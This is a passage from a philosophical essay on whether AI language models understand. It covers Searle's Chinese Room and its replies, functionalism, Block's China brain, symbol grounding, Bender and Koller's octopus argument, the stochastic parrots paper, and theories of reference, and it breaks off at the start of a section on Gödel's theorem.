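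They add that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one experiment, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgement or lower their confidence, while the models gave confident ratings. This is good evidence that agreement on the answer can hide a difference in judgement. But the researchers found that difference by examining more behaviour, so the experiment doesn't count against using behaviour as evidence. It also doesn't show that the models have no judgement, because people are often overconfident too.

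Some of what Marcus and his co-authors said about the limits of current systems is now out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but by December 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also played down the first proofs of open problems on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, saying that some of these problems were obscure rather than deep and that models had mostly searched through and recombined known techniques. The first objection does not apply to the later proofs of famous conjectures. It is harder to say how far those proofs recombine known techniques, but most human proofs do that too, and it would be strange to judge a mathematician's intelligence by it.

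The charge that developers train models to the test has lost force for the same reason, since no developer can train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. The charge still applies to scores on published tests. Success in mathematics and programming is also weaker evidence about other fields, because developers can train models intensively where a program can check the answers. The point about judging uncertain evidence concerns fields without such checks, so proofs do not refute it. Marcus and his co-authors also cite an estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

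## Could running a program ever amount to understanding?

Block's lookup table counts against behaviourism but not against functionalism, because a functionalist can say that the table lacks the right inner processing. John Searle went further and argued that no processing a program could specify, however sophisticated, would be enough for understanding. He rejected "strong AI", the claim that the right program would be enough, but did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

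### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, most people say no, although the story doesn't state this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they had a "script", general information about what happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said that such a program understood the story.

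Searle asked what it would be like to do what the program does. He imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for relating the symbols in one batch to those in another. He follows the rules to match symbols by shape alone and choose which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the symbols he returns answers, and the rules the program. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he doesn't know what the Chinese stories are about.

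Searle in the room does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running the program wouldn't make a computer understand Chinese either, since the computer has nothing he lacks. He thought the computer's understanding would be zero, rather than partial like his own understanding of German.

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in steps:

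1. Programs are syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols purely by their form.
2. Minds have semantic content. Thoughts are about things, and people attach meanings to words.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is neither the same thing as having a mind nor enough to produce one.

The room is meant to support the third premise. The man has all the syntax and none of the meaning, so it seems that syntax can't be enough for meaning. Searle also called this premise a logical truth, which is odd, because a logical truth shouldn't need a thought experiment to support it.

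The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in the same issue of Scientific American that the third premise already carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion (*Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland, 1990). The researchers Searle was attacking had bet that the right syntactic process, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have. Asserting that it couldn't would beg the question against them. So Searle's argument depends almost entirely on whether the Chinese room independently supports the premise.

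### Looking for understanding in the wrong place

The systems reply, which Searle first heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. He does the job of a computer's central processor, and the claim was that the whole system understands Chinese, not that the processor does.

Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head. The man no longer needs the room, and everything in the system is now in him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

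This doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's example that parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though few cricketers could solve one. Block and the philosopher David Cole compare the man who has memorised the program to someone with multiple personalities. Cole also points out that Searle hardly describes the conversation. If someone asks in Chinese about the answerer's breakfast, address or opinion of Mao, the answers won't describe Searle's. The same operator could even run a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, where the answers in each language report different memories and deny any knowledge of the other language. If anyone understands Chinese here, it apparently isn't Searle. This version is called the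 virtual mind reply, because the running program creates the mind in question.

Searle had considered a "subsystem" that understands Chinese. He said it would know only that one squiggle follows another, while the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But this assumes that the subsystem doesn't understand Chinese, which is what he had to prove. He also said that if using a program to turn inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it also runs programs. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks any program is enough. But defenders of the systems reply need only claim that the right program is enough, and a stomach doesn't run a program that can answer questions about a restaurant.

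The physicist Roger Penrose, who has his own argument against machine understanding based on Gödel's theorem, finds it very implausible that an understanding of Chinese could exist alongside the man's mind without affecting his consciousness at all. The idea is certainly strange, but so is a man who can carry out a program of this size in his head, and our sense of what is plausible comes from people who can't. Searle was right that the systems reply gives no reason, apart from the system's answers, to think the system understands. But he was offering a proof, and it fails if the system might understand when the man doesn't.

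### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics grant that the program in the room understands nothing, but they think this is because it is cut off from the world. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or eaten one. If engineers put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, these critics argue, perhaps its symbols would come to mean something. Searle replied that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this, and he couldn't learn what any of the symbols meant just by receiving more of them. He added that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up strong AI, because if understanding requires causal links to the world, a program alone isn't enough.

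He was right about that, but his reply about sitting inside the robot is weaker, because it again assumes that the man is the one who would have to understand. Suppose the robot destroys Tokyo while he follows his rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he isn't guilty, because he isn't the agent who did it. Similarly, he may not be the one who sees or understands. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the related objection that even if a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, other kinds might still be right. The problem of grounding is to say which links would be right, and it arises for language models whether or not Searle's argument succeeds.

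The brain-simulator reply proposes a different program, one that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads the story and answers the questions. Its defenders see no reason to say that she understands and the machine doesn't, since the machine does everything her brain does. Searle thought this an odd reply for a believer in strong AI, whose appeal was that we could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the computer with water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the pipes eventually produce the Chinese answers. Searle took it as obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

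But Searle is now relying on a different intuition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In the original room he could report from the inside that he understood nothing, whereas with the pipes he depends on our sense that plumbing can't understand. About three centuries ago, Leibniz used a similar intuition. He imagined a thinking machine the size of a mill, and said that a visitor inside would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find nothing that looked like understanding either, and Searle believes that brains do understand.

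His deeper objection is that a simulation is not the real thing. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar. He thought that a simulated brain would copy the pattern of neurons firing but leave out whatever about them produces meaning. But some simulations seem to be the real thing. A program that simulates someone doing long division gets the quotient, and a program that simulates a chess player plays chess. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like photosynthesis or long division, and examples of other processes can't settle that.

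### Other minds and slow rooms

Searle also discussed the reply that if behaviour is good enough evidence that other people understand, it should be good enough evidence that a computer does. This resembles Turing's answer to Jefferson. Searle answered that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He thought understanding couldn't be just computation and its output, because those can exist without it.

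This is a fair answer to a behaviourist, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular machine understands. Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it rational and even irresistible to credit it with mental states. He thought we should stop doing so once we learned that a program produced the behaviour. But learning this should change our minds only if the Chinese room argument has already shown that no program is enough for understanding.

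The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that if creatures that really understand behave exactly like creatures that don't, natural selection could not have favored one over the other, so it is unclear why understanding evolved. I don't think this is a problem for Searle.

Natural selection acts on whatever mechanisms happen to arise. If the mechanism that arose in animals produces understanding as well as useful behaviour, selection favoured both.

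Our intuition about the room may also depend on how slow and simple it seems. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about restaurants. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for every token it produces. A man doing one per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token.

The Churchlands showed how such a picture can mislead. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the Churchlands' example, a critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that electromagnetic forces could never be enough for light. The magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but their frequency is about $10^{15}$ times too low for human eyes to detect.

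Searle replied that the cases differ. Physicists can explain light by what electromagnetic waves cause, but symbols as such cause nothing except the next step of the program, so there is nothing more to discover about them. Nothing in the symbols fixes what they mean, either. Inside the room, he could decide to treat them as chess moves, while someone looking through the window could treat them as stock-market predictions.

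The magnet shows that a slow version of a process can be a poor guide to a fast one, but it doesn't show that the fast one understands. Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They expected programs of Schank's kind to fail because of their design, and had more hope for neural networks, which work more like brains. Searle answered with a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English, doing the work of a network's nodes and connections. None of them understands Chinese, and a machine that works one step at a time can compute anything a network can.

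Language models are neural networks, so if Searle's argument works, it works against them too. Nobody wrote them a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols, but a man with enough time and paper could do their arithmetic by hand and produce fluent Chinese. In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, Bishop (2020) similarly thinks that modern networks make mistakes because computation cannot understand anything. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had blamed those mistakes on a lack of causal reasoning.

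### The functionalist case

Functionalists also have positive reasons for thinking that the right organisation is enough for understanding. One is multiple realisability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in very different materials. For example, it seems possible for an extraterrestrial without neurons to be in pain or believe that it is raining.

Searle agreed that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He thought this was an empirical question, like whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Functionalists also accept that other materials could produce a mind, but they think those materials would have to reproduce the brain's organisation, while Searle thought they would have to reproduce its causal power to produce meaning.

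Another reason comes from imagining that surgeons gradually replace a brain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised this case in reply to Searle in 1980, and David Chalmers and others later developed it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron in an English speaker's brain with a chip that sends the same signals as the neuron would have sent, whatever signals it receives.
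2. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and so does she.
3. The surgeons repeat this until she has no neurons left.
4. If she no longer understands English, her understanding either vanished with a single neuron or faded gradually.
5. It is hard to believe that one neuron could make all the difference. But if her understanding faded, then at some stage she half understood her own words while insisting that nothing had changed.
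6. So she probably understands English throughout, and what matters is how the parts interact, not what they are made of.

Pylyshyn mocked the alternative, saying she would go on talking just as before but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines the case with the Chinese Room. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and surgeons replace them with artificial ones that Searle controls by radio, working valves and switches according to a program. Neither man knows about the other. As more neurons fail, Searle runs more of Otto's brain. Searle doesn't know what Otto is thinking, but that hardly seems a reason to deny that Otto is thinking it.

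The argument is not conclusive. It assumes that a neuron contributes to understanding only through the signals it sends, and someone who thinks the chemistry inside neurons produces meaning will reject this. We can't rely on the patient's word either, because the chips guarantee that she says exactly what she would have said without them. Still, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to accept that a person could be wrong about almost everything she seems to understand, with no fault in her reasoning or memory.

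Chalmers also found a gap between Searle's premises and his conclusion. A program written on paper is syntactic, but a running program is a physical process in which one state causes the next. Chalmers (2012) argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, that a system implements a computation only if its physical states cause one another in a pattern that matches the computation's formal states. He has compared programs to recipes. A recipe is just words, which can't make anything crumbly on their own, but someone who follows it gets a crumbly cake. Similarly, Searle's first premise is about the written program, while his conclusion is about the running one.

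Searle had anticipated part of this. A running program involves real causes, but they might be electric currents, flowing water or a man with a rule book, and the program doesn't specify which. So he thought that if one of these systems did understand, it would be because of its physical causes and not its program. Chalmers thinks the pattern of causes can be enough for understanding, whatever the causes are. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects that a computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace without heating anything. Chalmers agrees about furnaces, because heating requires a particular physical effect, but he thinks minds depend only on causal organisation. He supports this with the thought experiment about replacing neurons. The recipe comparison therefore shows that Searle's argument isn't a proof, but the case that organisation is enough for a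 mind still depends on whether neurons matter only through their signals.

### The nation of China

In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), Block objects to functionalism with a thought experiment about a whole population instead of one man. Every citizen of China gets a list of phone numbers. On a chosen day, certain citizens call everyone on their lists, anyone whose phone rings calls the people on their own list, and so on. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters, and the lists make this pattern match the firing of neurons in the brain of someone in pain. If pain is just a matter of causal organisation, then China is in pain, even if none of its citizens is. Block found that hard to believe. He was mainly interested in experience, but the same argument could be made about understanding a sentence.

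The systems reply does not answer Block, because he already doubts that the whole system has a mind. Functionalists can deny that the case meets their conditions. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each of China's 1.4 billion people would have to stand in for about sixty, and their calls would be far too slow to control a body in real time. But Block could imagine more people and faster phones. Most functionalists therefore have to accept that such a nation could have a mind, and explain why this seems absurd.

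To explain, Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons know about the chemicals they receive and release, but they don't understand English. They would find it ridiculous to suggest that together they produce someone who does, and they would be wrong. The citizens of Block's China might be wrong for the same reason, since they know only about their own phone calls. This weakens the intuition but doesn't show that it is false. We know that brains produce minds, but we don't know whether telephone networks can.

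### The wall that runs a word processor

In 1980 Searle assumed that whether a machine is running a program is a plain fact about the machine. He withdrew this assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association. He had already argued that symbols don't have meaning in themselves, and he now argued that physical things don't have symbols in themselves either.

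Searle pointed out that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to have a certain physical effect. In a computer, engineers treat one voltage as 0 and another as 1, but they could use water, cogs or trained pigeons instead, as long as they could read the states as 0s and 1s. Searle inferred that something computes only relative to an observer who reads it in this way. He compared computers to chairs. A rock may be shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as one until somebody uses it or regards it as a chair.

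If we can interpret an object's physical states however we like, almost any object counts as running a program. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Suppose WordStar goes through states A, B and C. The wall's molecules are arranged differently at each moment, so we can call the first arrangement A, the second B and the third C. Under that labelling, the wall has gone through the same states as the program. Egan says that Searle and Hilary Putnam both used this point to argue that explaining the mind by computation is trivial, and that Chalmers developed his account of implementation partly to answer them.

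Chalmers requires more than a matching sequence of states. A system implements a program only if its parts would also have responded correctly to different input. For example, if the typist had pressed the delete key at the second step, WordStar would have gone into a different state and removed a letter. The wall fails this test because we chose the labels to fit what it actually did, and nothing in it would have changed in the right way if someone had pressed a key. Very few objects have the causal structure of a word processor, and whether an object has it does not depend on an observer.

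Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he maintained that even then a physical state is computational only if someone assigns it that role. He may be right, but functionalists can give up the word "computation" and say that minds depend on causal organisation, which doesn't need an observer. They still have to explain what makes a state about hamburgers rather than chess, since the same organisation might fit both.

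The claim about observers also creates a problem for Searle's own argument. If nothing is a symbol except to an observer, then "it only manipulates symbols" describes how we regard a language model, not what happens inside it. Inside it, currents flow through silicon, and whether those currents can produce understanding is an empirical question by Searle's standards. In 1990 Searle accepted that it was logically possible for a computer's hardware to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he considered the idea scientifically out of the question. But he also said that science was largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states. Without knowing which properties of neurons produce them, he had little basis for being so sure that chips lack those properties.

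### Does understanding require consciousness?

Searle's 1980 paper was about understanding. By 2010 he described the Chinese room as showing that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change, but the change fits how he thought about meaning. When he says he understands English and not Chinese, he partly means that English words convey something to him when he reads them, while Chinese characters are just shapes. The philosopher Terence Horgan agrees that genuine thought about something requires experience. On this view, a machine without experiences understands nothing, however well it uses words.

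On the other side, much of human understanding seems to happen without our being aware of it. Someone who reads "she sat on the bank and watched the ducks" takes the bank to be the side of a river or pond, usually without noticing the word's other meaning or experiencing any effort to work it out. People who are asleep still understand English, in the sense that they haven't lost the ability. We also say that dogs and toddlers understand some words, even though we haven't settled what their experiences are like.

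In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness (experience) and access consciousness (information being available to many parts of a mind at once). Where understanding does depend on consciousness, Masley thinks it depends on access consciousness, which current AI models can reproduce. He blames the opposite view on a picture of the mind as a theatre, in which a little observer has to watch each thought before it counts as thinking.

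Searle allowed for unconscious mental states, but he later argued that a state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. The reader can notice the two meanings of "bank" if someone points them out, and the sleeper can wake up. Every example of unconscious understanding in humans comes from a being that is conscious at other times, so they can't show that something with no experiences at all could understand.

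One thought experiment makes it harder to say what experience adds to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hears "what's the sum of 5 and 7" and correctly answers 12, but has the inner experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. If she then uses the answer correctly, most of us would probably say that she understood the question and had a peculiar experience. This suggests that we judge understanding mainly by what a person can do with what she hears, not by how it feels. If so, researchers can look for understanding in a machine without first finding out whether it is conscious. If Searle is right, they would have to settle that first, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines yet.

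## Can words mean anything to a system trained on text?

Even if Searle's argument fails as a proof, it leaves a problem for machines that learn from text, because text connects words only to other words. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how you would learn Chinese if your only source was a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to other strings, and you would never learn what any of them stood for. Someone who already speaks another language and knows what people tend to write about might eventually manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Harnad thought nobody could learn a first language this way, but a language model has to learn its first language from text. It gets far more information from its text than a dictionary would provide, but *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*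 (2026) still describes text as ungrounded.

Harnad was criticising the AI of his time, in which programs applied explicit rules to symbols. As Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, this makes his criticism narrower than Searle's, which also covers neural networks. Harnad expected neural networks to be part of the solution. A network could learn from experience to recognise horses and stripes, and attach a name to each. The system could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. "Zebra" would inherit its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) extends the idea to a whole dictionary. A reader who already knows enough of the words in the definitions can learn the rest from the dictionary, but how many words are enough is an open question.

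So text can teach a great deal to a learner who already has some grounded words, but a model trained only on text doesn't seem to have any.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no system trained only on text can learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

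$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, which are the purposes people have in speaking, such as informing someone, asking for something or being sociable. A pair $(e, i)$ belongs to $M$ if people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. Understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$. Listeners rely on the words' conventional meanings and on what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a friend says that a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that this means putting a hand inside her coat.

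Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn from text alone what people intend by their words, or even what the words conventionally mean, because text contains only the words themselves. In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

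The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts, and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, so he can't build the catapult, but he remembers how B responded to similar messages and replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she reads meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

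Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. They were wrong, because two years later *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cited models that solved complex quantitative problems after training on text.

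The mistake matters because part of the octopus argument is a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give himself away eventually, since people keep thinking of new things to say and he would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a language model doesn't store its replies one by one, and it couldn't be a lookup table like Block's. Bender and Koller also discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without seeing any translations. They wrote that if these programs ever matched the ones that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding. Someone could say the same about any other success, so in the end the argument depends on their definition of meaning and not on what models can do.

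The point about the coconut holds up better. If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, he wouldn't know which was which, and it isn't obvious how more eavesdropping would help. Bender and Koller add that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German, and toddlers learn names from adults who are attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about toddlers, but weaker evidence about a system that learns in a different way and from vastly more language than any child hears.

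### The parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its best-known image, a parrot that repeats phrases without knowing what they mean. "Stochastic" refers to the role of chance in picking each token. The paper focuses more on the reader than the octopus story does. People tend to find meaning in fluent text even when nobody meant anything by it, as A did with the reply about her catapult.

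The literary scholar Ted Underwood (2021), in *latent spaces of culture*, was untroubled by this warning because historians regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, ruins and political trends, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. He is right that a text can be worth interpreting even if no author intended its meaning. But a historian can find meaning in a ruin that understands nothing, so his reply defends interpreting a model's output without showing that the model understands it. The parrot image has a different weakness. Parrots repeat what they hear, and a model that proves an open conjecture has done something else, whether or not it understands the proof.

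In 2026 Bender still held that language models handle form without meaning.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus story assumes what it should prove, that a word gets its meaning from its link to an object. We understand "justice" though nobody can point to it, and "perpetual motion machine" though none can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the bits of paper most of us picture. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, and intelligent ants might use dabs of scent. We would still recognise these as stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from relations like these to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, and think reference matters for some words and not for others.

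If Piantadosi and Hill are right, we can't tell whether a model has meanings from its training data alone. We have to find out how its internal states relate to one another. A model could learn the right relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its data included no zinc ions, but it often placed the parts of a protein correctly around the spot where one belongs.

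This is a good answer to the claim that text can't teach meaning at all. Suppose the octopus has learned that ropes stretch and fray, that coconuts are heavy, and that a catapult needs a firm base. He could then tell A that her frame is too light, which is much more than a polite reply. Piantadosi and Hill admit that he would still lack part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They compare him to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition. The word meant something to those people, even though their concept of water was incomplete.

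A critic can reply that relations among concepts never say which part of the world they describe. Searle similarly said that the symbols in his room could equally be about chess or the stock market. This objection becomes less convincing as the relations become more detailed, much as adding detail to an outline of a coast can narrow the islands it fits from a dozen to one. But somebody still has to compare the outline with the coast, and the octopus can't do that. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some interaction with the world. Seeing a cat must be able to prompt someone to say "this is a cat", and hearing the sentence must be able to prompt action.

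### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word can refer to something even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it. Suppose Luke has heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a single sentence, which said that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete, when in fact Kurt Gödel did. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his one substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have no such connection to Peano, so their sentence wouldn't be about anyone.

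Philosophers call this view externalism, because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Ordinary words work the same way as names. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", she has made a mistake about trees. Her word still refers to beeches, because she relies on how experts use it.

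Mandelkern and Linzen infer that a model's training text is more than bare form, because its words have histories that connect them to the world, whether or not the model can detect those connections. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. If he learned to converse normally, most people would accept that he refers to Peano when he writes the name "Peano".

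So a lack of sensory contact with things doesn't by itself prevent a model's words from referring to them. This tells us much less about whether the model understands those words. Luke refers to Peano with hardly any idea who Peano was. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia has the same history and refers to the same man, but the encyclopedia understands nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything.

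They also leave open whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. Belonging may require at least a slight intention to use words as other people do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it does, and that models have no such intentions. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the French emperor.

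Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the baseball bat, but most people would probably say her statement was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. Speakers' intentions also determine whom "he" refers to, whether "tall" means tall for a person or tall for a five-year-old, and whether "boot" means a shoe or part of a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that when a model without intentions produces such words, nothing determines what they mean.

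Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against machine intentions is weaker. On their account, intentions don't require conscious planning. Sita intends to talk about the mammal if her thought about a mammal explains why she says "bat". They say that a model fails even this test, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But that is true only until attention adjusts the vector to its context, and the adjusted vector helps to determine the output. They also point out that a model picks tokens partly at random, so it may give contradictory answers to the same question, whereas Sita might vary her words but would express the same belief. This is a reason to doubt that the model has a settled belief on that question, but not that it has any beliefs at all, since it consistently answers that Paris is in France.

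A critic can still object that the model's inner states are about patterns of words, not animals or sports equipment. This objection is about grounding, and it is hard to answer for a model trained only on text.

### Giving the octopus a camera

In a 2022 survey of language researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language (cited in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The survey came before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. The leading systems also now learn from more than text, so the survey question no longer applies to them.

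Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they accepted that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training also included some form of grounding. By their definition, most leading systems of 2026 aren't just language models, so their 2020 argument doesn't apply to those systems as it stands.

The change is clearest with computer code. Bender and Koller took a program's meaning to be a function from inputs to outputs. They imagined training a model on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub without showing it what any program does. They thought it unfair to ask such a model to predict a program's output, since its training would not have taught it how. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped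 to recognise these tests would have partial grounding. Developers now go much further. They run the code a model writes and use the results to train it, which provides evidence about the relation between inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller called meaning.

With ordinary language, the grounding is less complete. Bender and Koller imagined a model that had seen a great deal of text and many photographs, but had no information about which words went with which pictures. They said it couldn't answer a question such as how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Developers train current models on pictures together with text about them, and these models can answer such questions and pick out the coconut. This meets a good part of Harnad's test for grounding, which was whether a system could discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He added that passing the test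 wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning.

Pictures don't teach a model what a coconut weighs or tastes like, and it still learns most of its vocabulary mainly from text. This may matter less than it seems, because once some words are grounded, others can be grounded through descriptions that use them, as in Harnad's zebra example. People understand "glacier" this way if they have read about glaciers but never seen one. Nobody knows how many words a model needs to ground directly, or how reliably it connects the rest to them.

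Searle objects that a robot's camera only supplies more symbols. This is true in a sense, because software turns a photograph into numbers before the model processes it. But an optic nerve also delivers only electrical pulses to the brain. In both cases, the signals matter because they depend on what is in front of the lens or the eye, and because the system can use them to tell one thing from another.

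By acting on the world, a system can learn things that it can't learn from pictures. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses this feedback to adapt what it does. If the octopus could build catapults and watch them fail, he would learn things about rope that he hadn't learned from any message. Most current agents act on files, programs and websites, so they get much better feedback about "delete" than about "rope". What an agent learns during a task usually doesn't change its parameters unless the task is part of its training.

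Whether a system has communicative intent is harder to settle. Suppose a coding agent needs to delete some files and first asks the user for permission. The question has a purpose, and the agent's next step depends on the answer. This looks like asking someone for something, which is one of Bender and Koller's examples of communicative intent. A critic may say that the purpose belongs to the user or the developer, but a receptionist who asks for your name also serves someone else's purposes, and she still means the question. The critic has to say what more an intention requires. Mandelkern and Linzen mention consciousness, self-representation and goals of one's own as possible answers, but philosophers don't agree on any of them.

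Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that meaning depends on a practice in which speakers take on commitments, others can challenge them, and speakers bear the consequences of being wrong. At present only the human side of a conversation with a model does any of this, so he thinks people supply the meaning, however capable the model becomes. He leaves open whether future institutions could make machines accountable in this way. Nobody can hold a chatbot to a promise as we hold a person to one, but being accountable for what one says is different from understanding it. Fenoglio treats the question of whether models understand as secondary, so he could be right about commitments even if a model knows what a coconut is.

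## Is there something human minds do that no computer can?

Searle's argument would hold even if a computer could do everything a person does. Other critics have argued that no computer could, or that nobody could ever build one that did. Most of them predict that machines will fail at something, which makes their arguments easier to test than Searle's.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further sentences from them, all exact enough for a computer to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In his first incompleteness theorem, the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that the system can't prove.

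Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a sentence about numbers could also be about proofs. For any such system F, he constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". He then reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose F proves G(F). F is able to check proofs, so it also proves that a proof of G(F) exists. But G(F) means that no such proof exists, so F is inconsistent.
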